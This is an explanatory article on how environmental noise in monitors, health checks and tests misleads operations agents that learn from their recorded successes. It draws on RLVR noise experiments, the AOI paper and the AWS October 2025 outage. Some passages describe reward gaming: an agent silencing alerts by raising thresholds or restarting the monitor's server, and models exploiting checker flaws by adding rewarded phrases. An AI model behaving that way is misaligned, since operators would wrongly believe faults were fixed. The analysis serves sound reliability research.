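# How environmental noise misleads operations agents that learn from feedback

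## How operations agents learn from their results

An operations agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that diagnoses and repairs faults in running computer systems such as websites, databases and payment services. It does part of the work of on-call engineers. Some of these agents also learn from experience by recording what they tried and how it turned out, then using that record when a similar fault occurs. The record can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, if a fault ends by itself a minute after the agent restarts a server, the agent records the restart as the fix.

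### One incident, from change to recovery

Suppose an online shop's software can hold up to 200 connections at once to its order database. One afternoon, an engineer editing a configuration file accidentally cuts the limit to 20. Traffic is light, so this causes no problems at first. In the evening, traffic rises, requests queue for a free connection, and many time out.

The software emits data about itself, called telemetry: metrics (numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs (dated lines of text) and traces (the path of a single request through the programs that serve it). A monitor is a program that reads telemetry or probes a service and reports whether the service is healthy. The monitor on the checkout page raises an alert when more than 5% of requests have failed for five minutes. Alerts from the payment and delivery services follow because both depend on checkout.

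The operations agent starts from these alerts. The metrics show the database nearly idle, so overload doesn't explain them. The traces show requests waiting for a connection, and the log of recent changes contains the afternoon's edit. The agent concludes that the edit caused the failures and performs a rollback, restoring the previous version of the configuration. Then it checks the outcome. The error rate falls below 1%, the service answers its health check (a small test request that a monitor sends every few seconds), and the incident closes.

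### The learning loop

A learning agent works in a loop of six steps: observation, action, verdict, record, update and reuse. After the agent acts, a monitor, a test or a person checks the result and supplies the verdict, which is the success or failure recorded for the action. The agent then writes a record of the situation, its action and the verdict, such as "checkout timeouts and idle database, rolled back the connection limit, success". An update uses one or more of these records to change the agent. In reuse, the changed agent handles a new incident, and the loop starts again.

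The monitor measured only the error rate, so the loop had to infer from timing whether the action was right. If the agent had instead restarted the payment service just as customers were going to bed, the error rate would have fallen with the limit still at 20. The restart would have received the same rating as the rollback, even though it fixed nothing.

### What an update can change

An update can change the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This training needs many records and expensive hardware, and it also changes how the model behaves in situations that no record covered. Engineers can restore an older copy of the model, but they cannot easily remove the effect of one bad record.

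A much simpler update changes a numerical estimate of how well each action works. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a method for choosing again and again among a fixed set of actions with unknown success rates while learning those rates from the results. The usual update after the *n*th try of an action is:

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / *n*

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If restarting a server has worked in 6 of 10 tries, its estimated success rate is 0.60. A success on the eleventh try raises the estimate to about 0.64, and a failure lowers it to about 0.55. One wrongly recorded result therefore shifts the estimate by 1/11 here, but by only 1/101 after a hundred tries. More tries do not correct for errors that keep occurring. If monitors record a tenth of failed restarts as successes, the estimate for an action that works 60% of the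 time settles at 0.64.

A bandit must also sometimes try actions that look inferior, which is called exploration. Without exploration, an early failure can lead an agent to abandon a good repair, and it then never makes the further tries that would correct its estimate. Exploration does little harm in online advertising, where most bandits are used, but each experiment on a broken payment system prolongs the outage.

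The third kind of update is a written lesson. The agent writes a rule, playbook or skill from past runs and reads it in later ones. SDO, an operator that writes its own playbooks, learns this way. After the shop's incident, the lesson might be, "When checkout times out and the database is idle, look for a recent change to the connection limit." The agent can write this lesson after one incident, and an engineer can read, correct or delete it. But the lesson doesn't show how many tries it is based on unless the agent adds a count, so a lesson from one lucky recovery can look the same as a lesson from fifty sound ones.

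### AOI, an example of weight training

In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of an operations agent on past runs. Their system divides the work among several agents. An Observer plans the investigation but runs no commands, and a Probe runs read-only commands. An Executor runs commands that change something, but only those matching a fixed list of permitted patterns. A Compressor shortens the output for the Observer. The trained agent is the Observer, which uses Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

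The raw material came from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which attempted the 86 tasks of AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in three applications on live clusters of machines. It solved 49 and failed 37. The researchers took 23 of the successful runs for training the Observer and stripped them of retries and dead ends. At each point in such a run the Observer proposes four possible next steps, and another language model, the judge, scores each between 0 and 1. Sound reasoning and the choice of the right component make up 60% of the score. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each proposal with its three rivals:

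advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the judge scores all four proposals 0.1 too high, the error cancels, but if it wrongly favours one of them, training carries that error into the weights. When the proposals are almost equally good, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies tiny differences, so scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give nearly the same advantages as the first set.

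When a run fails, a second trained model, the Evolver, receives the problem description, the failed run and a successful run on a similar fault, and writes a corrected list of commands. This list is added to the Observer's prompt for the next attempt. The paper's subtitle refers to turning failed trajectories into training signals, but Yang and colleagues trained the weights of both models only on successful runs, to keep the training data correct. Learning from a failure is therefore more like adding a written lesson to the prompt than like training the weights.

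Dividing the work into roles helped even before any training. With the same Qwen model, AOI solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 41.9% for STRATUS, an earlier multi-agent system. To measure the effect of training, the researchers held out 63 tasks, 48 of which involved fault types absent from the Observer's training.

| Task | Number of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AOI before training | AOI after training |
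|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: is something wrong? | 22 | 54.5% | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Localization: which component? | 22 | 40.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Root cause analysis: what kind of fault? | 12 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Mitigation: repair it | 7 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All | 63 | 41.3% | 33.7% | 42.9% |

The lead over the larger model is one task, 27 against 26. Nearly all of the gain from training is in detection. Localization got slightly worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to longer searches, in which the trained Observer took about nine more steps per task, found several components with symptoms, and sometimes named one that was only affected by a fault elsewhere. Mitigation did not change because the Executor, which writes the repair commands, was not trained.

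The Evolver's corrected plans had a smaller effect. On the 37 tasks that Sonnet had failed, they raised the untrained Observer's average success from 24.9% to 29.7%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five runs fell from 54% to 49%. The agent became more consistent but did not solve a wider range of tasks. The plans barely changed the trained Observer's average success (33.5% to 33.8%), and no version of the system solved any of the three mitigation tasks in this group. Claude Opus 4.5's grades for the Evolver's plans rose from 7.18 to 8.27, but the same model had supplied the rewards in the Evolver's training, so the count of solved tasks is better evidence.

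Repairs are unusually easy to judge in AIOpsLab because the experimenters insert the fault and know what it is and when it began. In one scenario they deleted the setting that tells a cluster how to provide storage, and the databases could not start. The agent restored the setting and restarted the programs. Nineteen minutes after the fault, an automatic check that finished within seven seconds found all 12 programs running and every service healthy. An operations team in a real company doesn't know the fault in advance, and a service that passes a seven-second check may fail again within the hour. The benchmark's faults also don't include a broken monitor, an unrelated second incident or a redesign of the system between training and test. Yang and colleagues did not measure how AOI would perform if some of the runs labelled successful in its training set had been failures.

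### Deployed agents with a memory of past incidents

The agents on the market mostly learn through stored notes. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, previewed its DevOps Agent in late 2025 and made it generally available in 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). The agent is now called AWS Ops Agent. AWS describes a sequence close to the one in the shop. The agent proposes an operation, along with its target and the steps for undoing it. It then waits for a person's approval, acts, and confirms that the problem is gone.

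According to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*, the DevOps Agent keeps one text file per monitor, listing past causes of that alarm and the evidence from each investigation. A separate learning agent updates the files once a day, and the main agent reads the matching file before it sorts a new alert. A file disappears after two weeks without an update. According to AWS's *What's new*, AWS added a store of "reflections", lessons that the agent derives when a user corrects a past investigation, in September 2026, and a review that labels a finished investigation helpful or not helpful in October. In November, AWS added automatic reviews of a sample of investigations, according to its *Document history*.

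Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent also keeps a memory across investigations. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* lists its contents as the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and those that did not. The agent extracts this information 30 minutes after a conversation goes quiet, and in a later incident it looks first at past sessions on the same resource. Because the agent waits only for people to stop typing, a repair that fails after an hour could already be in the memory as a step that worked.

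Bits, the agent of the monitoring company Datadog, automatically stores root causes after each investigation, along with users' corrections and confirmations. Datadog calls every investigation a feedback loop that makes the agent faster and smarter. AWS and Microsoft make similar claims, but neither company's description of its agent's memory includes an error rate for stored causes or remedies.

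Microsoft's Triangle System, an internal forerunner, has used agents since mid-2024 to decide whether a new incident belongs to a given team, based on past incidents and troubleshooting guides. Microsoft reported in early 2025 that the agents were 90% accurate and that one team's time to bring an incident under control had fallen by 38%. The agents route incidents to people and don't repair anything, so an engineer usually discovers a wrong decision soon after.

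### Non-adversarial noise and where it enters

Non-adversarial noise is any error in what an agent observes, or in its record of an action's result, that the system, its monitors or the people around it cause in normal operation, without anyone intending to mislead the agent. Datadog's documentation lists typical sources for customers to write down, such as nightly batch jobs that raise processor load between 02:00 and 02:30, or a new software version that raises error rates while it is released to a few users first. An agent that tries to repair the nightly spike at 02:25 will see it disappear five minutes later, whether or not the repair had any effect.

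An attacker who forges log entries or plants a false lesson can produce the same wrong record as noise. But an attacker chooses the error for its effect and adapts to defences, while a scheduled batch job runs whatever the agent does. Safeguards such as averaging over many incidents work against some kinds of noise but may fail against an attacker. Noise can be random or systematic. Given the true result, a random error is unrelated to what the agent did, while a systematic error depends on the action or the situation, as when a monitor always reports "healthy" during a restart.

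Hard tasks also produce failures, but these failures are real. Before training, AOI attempted each of the 86 tasks five times. It failed every run on 29 tasks, succeeded every run on 14, and had mixed results on the other 43. Most of that variation probably comes from the agent, which samples its steps partly at random. The verdict on a single run can therefore be correct and still be weak evidence of whether the agent's method is good. More runs resolve that uncertainty, but they don't correct for a faulty monitor, because it repeats the same error.

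Finally, reward gaming means that the agent gets a successful verdict without fixing the problem, for example by raising the alert threshold until the alarm stops. The agent's own action causes the error in the feedback. The line between gaming and accident is not sharp. An agent may restart a server that happens to host the monitor, which stops the alert and is recorded as a success. If updates then favour the restart, the agent learns a habit of silencing monitors.

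In the shop's incident, noise could have entered at every step of the loop:

| Step | How noise could enter |
|---|---|
| Observation | The database's metrics arrive ten minutes late and describe the quiet afternoon. |
| Action | The rollback command reports completion, but the running software never reloads the file. |
| Verdict | The error rate falls because customers leave, or stays high because a supplier's service fails at the same moment. |
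| Record | The agent restarted the payment service just before the rollback, and the record credits the restart. |
| Update | One fault set off forty alerts, and the update counts forty successful repairs. |
| Reuse | The shop has since moved to a database without a connection limit, and the lesson sends the agent to look for one. |

The usual measure of noise, *J*, is the fraction of the true signal that survives verdict errors, so it covers only the third of these steps. In the last step, the lesson can be wrong even if every verdict behind it was correct.

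## Spurious success and spurious failure

A spurious success is a recorded success that does not show the agent's action was right, and a spurious failure is a recorded failure that does not show the action was wrong. Either record can still be accurate. For example, a website may really have recovered after the agent restarted it, but only because a supplier repaired a network cable at the same moment.

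A verdict can mislead in four ways:

| What went wrong | Example of a spurious success | Example of a spurious failure |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is wrong about the system's state. | The health check passes, but customers still cannot pay. | The repair worked, but a broken monitor keeps reporting errors. |
| The verdict is right, but the action did not cause the result. | Errors stop after a useless restart because traffic falls at night. | A correct rollback coincides with an unrelated network outage. |
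| The verdict belongs to another attempt. | Two agents work on one service, and the log credits the wrong one with the repair. | A late alert about the first attempt marks the second as failed. |
| The verdict was right once and no longer holds. | Restarts cured version 4 of a program, but version 5 is slow for another reason. | A rollback failed last year for lack of a backup, and the team now keeps backups. |

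These cases need different remedies. A better monitor helps only when the verdict is wrong about the system. To find out whether an action caused a recovery, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. A verdict recorded under the wrong attempt has to be moved to the right one, and an outdated verdict requires a new test.

### The arithmetic of wrong verdicts

Wrong verdicts about the system's state are the easiest of the four cases to put into numbers. Let *a* be the false-success rate, the share of truly failed repairs that a monitor records as successes. Let *b* be the false-failure rate, the share of truly successful repairs that it records as failures. If a repair truly works in a share *p* of incidents, its recorded successes come from two sources: the true successes that the monitor recognises, *p*(1 − *b*), and the failures that it misses, (1 − *p*)*a*. Together they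 give:

recorded success rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* = *a* + *J* × *p*

The factor *J* = 1 − *a* − *b* is called Youden's index, after the statistician who proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests. A repair that worked gets a success verdict with probability 1 − *b*, and one that failed gets it with probability *a*. *J* is the difference between the two. A perfect monitor has a *J* of 1. If *J* is 0, a success verdict is equally likely whether the repair worked or failed, so it contains no information about the repair. If *J* is negative, a success verdict is more likely after a failed repair.

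Suppose that for a certain fault a rollback truly works 80% of the time and a restart 50%, and that the monitor has *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, so *J* = 0.85. The recorded rates are then:

- rollback: 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.78
- restart: 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.525

The rollback still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.255. The number of trials needed to tell two success rates apart grows roughly with 1/gap², so the errors multiply that number by about 1/*J*², which is 1.4 here. A standard test (5% significance, 80% chance of detecting the difference) needs about 36 trials of each repair with perfect verdicts and 51 with these. At *J* = 0.5 the factor is 4, and at *J* = 0.3 it is 11.

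The same factor appears in the theory of bandits. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies bandits whose users randomly falsify some of their feedback to protect their privacy. Its upper limit on regret, the total success lost by not choosing the best action every time, grows with 1/*J*².

*J* varies widely among real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that grade a language model's answers during training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a program that compares answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was about 0.90. A language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its *J* was about 0.50. By the 1/*J*² rule, the judge would require about three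 times as many trials as the program.

A team that knows *a* and *b* can recover the true rate by inverting the formula: (0.525 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.50. This corrects the average but doesn't restore the lost trials. It is also hard in operations, because measuring *a* and *b* requires independently verified results for a sample of repairs.

An agent that writes a lesson after a single incident has no average to correct. It needs to know how far to trust one verdict, which depends on how often the repair works. With the same monitor as before:

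| True success rate of the repair | Share of recorded successes that are wrong | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 3% | 18% |
| 95% | 1% | 51% |

When almost nothing fixes a fault, about half of the recorded successes are false, even though the monitor misses only a tenth of failures. An agent would also be most inclined to learn from successes on such faults. For a routine repair that nearly always works, recorded failures are less reliable than recorded successes.

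### Errors that depend on the action

So far the errors have been random, because *a* and *b* have been the same for both repairs. As an example of a systematic error, suppose the monitor reads a stored "healthy" reply for several minutes after a restart, and so misses 70% of failed restarts but still only 10% of failed rollbacks.

| | Rollback | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
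| False-success rate *a* | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| False-failure rate *b* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *J* | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Recorded success rate | 0.78 | 0.825 |

The worse repair now has the better record. *J* is positive for both repairs, so each verdict is still informative on its own, but ranking the repairs by their records gives the wrong order. More trials make the agent more certain of that order. In this example, the order reverses once the false-success rate for restarts passes 0.61. If restarts truly worked 75% of the time, it would reverse above 0.27.

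False failures can also reverse the order. If rollbacks take ten minutes to have an effect and the monitor checks the result after five, it might record 40% of successful rollbacks as failures. The rollback's recorded success rate then drops to 0.50, below the 0.525 of a restart with ordinary errors. Gajane and colleagues' bandits can handle error rates that differ between actions, but only because the algorithm is given each action's rates in advance.

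Learning makes a systematic error more frequent. The agent might at first restart in 10% of incidents and roll back in the rest, then follow its records and restart in 90%. With the numbers in the table, the true success rate falls from 77% to 53%, while the recorded rate rises from 78% to 82%. The monitor's overall false-success rate rises from 23% to 67%, although the monitor has not changed. A measurement of the monitor's accuracy taken before the agent began to learn would no longer apply.

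Errors that depend on the situation have a similar effect if the agent uses different actions in different situations. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. If a monitor behaved this way, a repair used only on difficult faults would look much worse than an equally good one used on easy faults.

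### Experiments with wrong rewards

Researchers have tested these effects mainly by training language models on mathematics and programming problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or another model checks each answer and supplies the reward. The training method is often GRPO, which AOI also uses. Because the experimenters can check which answers are actually correct, they can add errors to the rewards and measure how much those errors harm training.

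None of this involves outages or repairs, so applying the results to operations agents is an inference. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checking agents' work, as opposed to single answers. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes during GRPO training when the checker makes random errors. In the simplest version:

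rate of change of *w* = −*η* × (*J* / *σ*) × *w*² × (1 − *w*)²

Here *η* sets the size of the training steps and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 Python problems. They judged the model's programs with unit tests, which run a program on examples and compare the output with the expected result, and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems.

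| *J* | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

At *J* = 0 the model learned almost nothing, and just below that point training destroyed nearly all of its ability. At *J* = 0.3, false successes did more harm than false failures, probably because the model got most problems wrong at first. With a false-success rate of 0.70, about five in six rewarded answers were wrong at the start of training, whereas with a false-failure rate of 0.70, rewards were rare but always went to correct answers. An agent that faces difficult faults is in the same position, because most of its attempts fail.

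*J* alone doesn't predict how much error a model can withstand. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a *J* of only 0.2. Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, fell to 0% when they flipped only 30% of rewards. *J* was then 0.4, for which Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow learning rather than collapse.

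Lv and colleagues attribute Qwen's tolerance to reasoning skills it already had. In another experiment, they rewarded it for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and its score peaked at 70.2%. The rewards apparently brought out an existing ability more than they taught a new one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that models withstand wrong rewards on tasks they are already good at, and gain little from such rewards on other tasks. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models improved on new problems even after training on almost completely corrupted answers, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

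By analogy, an operations agent may withstand wrong verdicts about well-known faults, such as a full disk, because these faults appear often in the underlying language model's training data. It is probably more vulnerable to wrong verdicts about a company's own software, where verdicts are its main source of information.

The grouping of errors also matters. Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together. In GRPO, this reverses every advantage in the group, so training still moves in the right direction on average as long as fewer than half of the groups are flipped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Performance fell by less than one percentage point with up to 20% of groups flipped, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of nearly three points. It fell by about two points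 at 30% and substantially at 40%.

When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual answers, the model's best score fell by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 when they flipped 10% of groups. This result rests on only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in individual answers to be nearly harmless. An operations agent usually has no group of answers to learn from, because it makes one attempt at an outage and nobody can replay the outage to compare several repairs.

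#### Consistent errors

Random flips may also be too easy a test, because real checkers and answer keys tend to repeat the same mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answers from an earlier experiment and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, a Qwen mathematics model trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower than one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers were mistakes the model already tended to make, and training rewarded them.

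Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. These errors are more like those in operations than randomly flipped labels are, because an incident label that an engineer gets wrong stays wrong every time the agent trains on it.

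In these experiments the model could not do anything to cause an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that a model could learn to cause or avoid. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that had a deliberate flaw:

- When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and training was slower but still worked.
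- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly continued to reason correctly and added the word. Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracy as 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.
- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models wrote what looked like program code, followed by invented output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, far below the roughly 20% at the start of training.

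The harm therefore depended on how good the answers containing the rewarded phrase otherwise were. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contained a given phrase. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if those answers were worse than average, while progress usually stalled at a lower level if they were better.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training result. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused a plateau. One that accepted only answers that erred in one direction made fewer errors at first but led to a worse result, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimates. In operations, the counterpart of "python" would be a type of action that silences the monitor but tends to be a bad repair, and an agent that learns from the monitor would come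 to prefer it.

In the milder cases, when a perfect checker replaced the flawed one in every tenth training step, most of the models that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required a perfect checker in every second step, and even then the models usually kept the habit that the flawed checker rewarded.

### Whether random errors only slow learning

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate". As long as *J* is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. By their estimate, a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. This 1/*J* factor is smaller than the 1/*J*² above because it describes the average direction of training and leaves out the chance variation from having few results.

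If a team can pay for only a fixed amount of training, a delay leaves it with a worse agent. Rad and colleagues' runs all ended after 1,410 steps. By then correct rewards had added 8.0 points, while *J* = 0.7 had added 5.8 and *J* = 0.3 only 1.8 or 3.2. The noisy runs were still improving, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up.

In some setups, even unlimited training would not close the gap. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes training more stable. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty, random errors strictly lower the final accuracy. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the original model. In their experiments, the drop in accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi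 suggest that part of this drop came from leaving out clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the model.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the checker's error rates and correct the updates for them, much like inverting the formula for a bandit. With real checkers, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. The method assumes that errors are random. A related correction did not help noticeably when Zhu and Kang tried it on consistently wrong answers.

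With few trials, chance alone can make an agent rank two repairs in the wrong order, and an agent that doesn't explore may never correct the mistake. If it tries the rollback that works 80% of the time and the restart that works 50% of the time, five times each, and every verdict is correct, the restart records more successes 8% of the time and at least as many 24% of the time. The monitor's random errors (*a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05) raise these figures to 11% and 29%. Most of the risk therefore comes from the small number of trials, and the wrong verdicts add a little.

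How much the delay matters depends on how often a fault occurs. Comparing the two repairs reliably takes 72 incidents with perfect verdicts (36 for each repair) and 102 with random errors. For a fault that occurs every day, the wait grows from about two and a half months to three and a half, so the errors do little more than slow learning. For a fault that occurs once a month, it grows from six years to eight and a half, and the system will probably have changed long before the agent can tell which repair is better.

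## Unreliable monitors, health checks and tests

False-success and false-failure rates summarise specific defects in the programs that report whether an action succeeded. A health check can alternate between passing and failing, a metric can arrive late or stop arriving, and a monitor can check a working part of the system while customers depend on a broken one. Agents also use software tests to check changes to code and configuration. These tests have similar defects, which researchers have measured much more thoroughly than errors in health checks.

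### Flapping, missing data and late data

A health check is flapping when its result keeps alternating between healthy and failing. The cause can be an unstable service, such as a server that answers only while it has free memory, or a badly configured check, such as one that allows one second for a reply that usually takes 0.9 seconds.

A single reading of a flapping check can mislead an agent about whether a repair worked. If a faulty server passes 60% of its checks, a useless repair will appear to work 60% of the time. Likewise, a correct repair will appear to fail 40% of the time if a healthy server fails 40% of its checks.

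Missing data mostly lead to spurious successes. Many alerts fire when a number crosses a limit, such as an error rate above 5%. If a server stops sending metrics, no number crosses the limit and the alert stops firing. An agent that takes this as proof of recovery is most likely to be wrong after an action that made things worse, such as a restart that the server never came back from. A team can instead treat missing data as a failure, but then a correct repair counts as a failure if the server is healthy and only the program that collects its metrics has stopped.

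Outages often disrupt monitoring along with the system being monitored. After an outage in December 2021, AWS (2021) explained that its internal network hosts both its monitoring and its internal DNS, which translates names into network addresses. In July 2024, a fault in AWS's data-streaming service disrupted several other services, including CloudWatch Logs, which stores customers' logs. The disruption lasted almost seven hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*.

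*Muslim* (2026) describes a simple way to detect silent failures in a voice assistant that answers questions about Islam. The assistant's website can keep responding normally while the machine that runs the assistant is down. The developers made that machine send a signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals to a program separate from both the machine and the website. If the heartbeat stops, the program reports an outage. A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running, so the developers also collect reports of errors that the assistant suppresses to keep a conversation going.

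Late data can produce either error. A dashboard that runs ten minutes behind still shows the fault after a successful repair, and still shows a healthy system after a repair that broke something. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025 that began when customers' computers could no longer find the address of DynamoDB, AWS's database service. AWS restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but many computers had stored the faulty answer and could connect only when it expired, at some point before 2:40. A test at 2:30 from a computer that still held the faulty answer would have recorded a correct repair as a failure.

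The fault happened partly because the program that updates the DNS records relied on an outdated check result. Before it starts to apply a plan, the program checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. One copy of the program correctly passed this check but then ran into unusual delays, and by the time it wrote its plan, another copy had already applied a newer one. The old plan replaced the new one, a clean-up process deleted the old plan, and all the addresses for the service disappeared.

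### Gray failure

In 2017, Peng Huang and colleagues described "gray failure", in which partial faults hurt users while failure detectors report that the system is healthy. *Gray failure* (2017), a review of their paper on Microsoft's Azure cloud, lists severe slowness, random packet loss, unreliable storage and memory shortages as examples. Li and Huang (2024) argued in *Gray Failure*, a talk about the same problem at Azure, that its key feature is "differential observability", meaning that problems affect applications but the detectors may miss them.

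Gray failure mainly produces false successes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that a server can respond to network probes and return the code for a successful web request even though one of its processor cores is faulty. If an agent restarts such a server and the health check passes, the agent records a success even though customers are still waiting.

Automated systems can also miss a failure when the failing software still responds. *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling* (2025) reports that the front page of a demonstration shop returned a success code after its shopping-cart service had failed. The autoscaler, a program that adds servers when a service struggles, therefore took no corrective action. AWS's support site had a safeguard that bypassed an account-information system if that system failed to respond. During the October 2025 outage, the system returned invalid responses,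 so the safeguard did not engage and the site blocked legitimate customers.

It is hard to say how often monitors and users disagree. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared failures on cloud companies' status pages with failures that users reported. The two sources overlapped on major failures, but only a little across all failures. Companies rarely publish every failure, and users don't report every problem they see, so the comparison doesn't give an error rate for the monitors.

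### The AWS outage of October 2025

Later in the same outage, wrong health checks led AWS's automation to remove healthy machines from service. The checks belonged to Network Load Balancer, which distributes incoming connections over a customer's servers. When a machine fails its check, the automation takes it out of DNS so that new connections go elsewhere. AWS's summary gives this sequence for October 20, in Pacific time:

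1. The database fault had prevented AWS from starting new virtual servers overnight. At 5:28 a.m., new servers were starting again, and the system that sends them their network settings began to work through a large backlog.
2. The health-check system brought new servers into service before their settings had fully arrived. As a result, some checks failed even though the load balancer's machines and the customers' servers behind them were healthy.
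3. The results alternated. The automation removed machines after a failed check and returned them after the next success. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52.
4. The alternation increased the load on the health-check system and delayed its checks. This triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire group of data centres, and took more capacity out of service.
5. Applications had more connection errors if their remaining capacity could not carry the load. From 7:04, failed checks also caused the shutdown of servers inside Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs.
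6. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service, which ended the increase in connection errors.
7. Network settings were arriving at normal speed by 10:36, and engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

No learning agent was involved, and AWS's automation did not change its rules in response to the results. But suppose an agent had removed the machines and used the next health check to judge whether each removal had worked. When a healthy machine failed a check, the agent would have removed it, and when the next check passed, it would have recorded a success. Each time the checks went from failing to passing, it would have recorded another false success, while customers had fewer machines to connect to.

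The same agent would probably have recorded the engineers' solution as a failure. Switching off failover did not repair the network settings, which kept arriving late for up to another hour, so some checks probably continued to fail. An agent that judged the action by customers' connection errors would have correctly recorded a success. Even then, a lesson such as "switch off failover when health checks fail" would be dangerous, because following it in an ordinary outage would keep sending customers to machines that really are broken.

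AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. This reduces the damage from wrong results but doesn't make the checks more accurate. With such a limit, an agent that learns from the checks would break less but still store the same false records.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Usually the code is fine and the failures are false. But if the code has an intermittent fault, such as two processes occasionally overwriting each other's data, the passes are misleading. An operations agent encounters flaky tests when it changes code or configuration and gets feedback from a continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests each change.

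The best-known figures are ten years old. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google were flaky and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. This share is much higher than 1.5% because real faults are rare. For example, if 1,000 results include 15 false failures and 3 true ones, 83% of the failures are false.

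*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined almost 4.9 million CI runs (builds) from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Excluding reruns caused by GitHub's approval rules, it found 52,610 rerun builds. In 68% of these, part of the build both passed and failed on the same code. These inconsistent builds were only 0.7% of all builds, but the true share must be higher because most builds ran only once. Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the false failures, network problems for 16%, and trouble obtaining dependencies for 6%.

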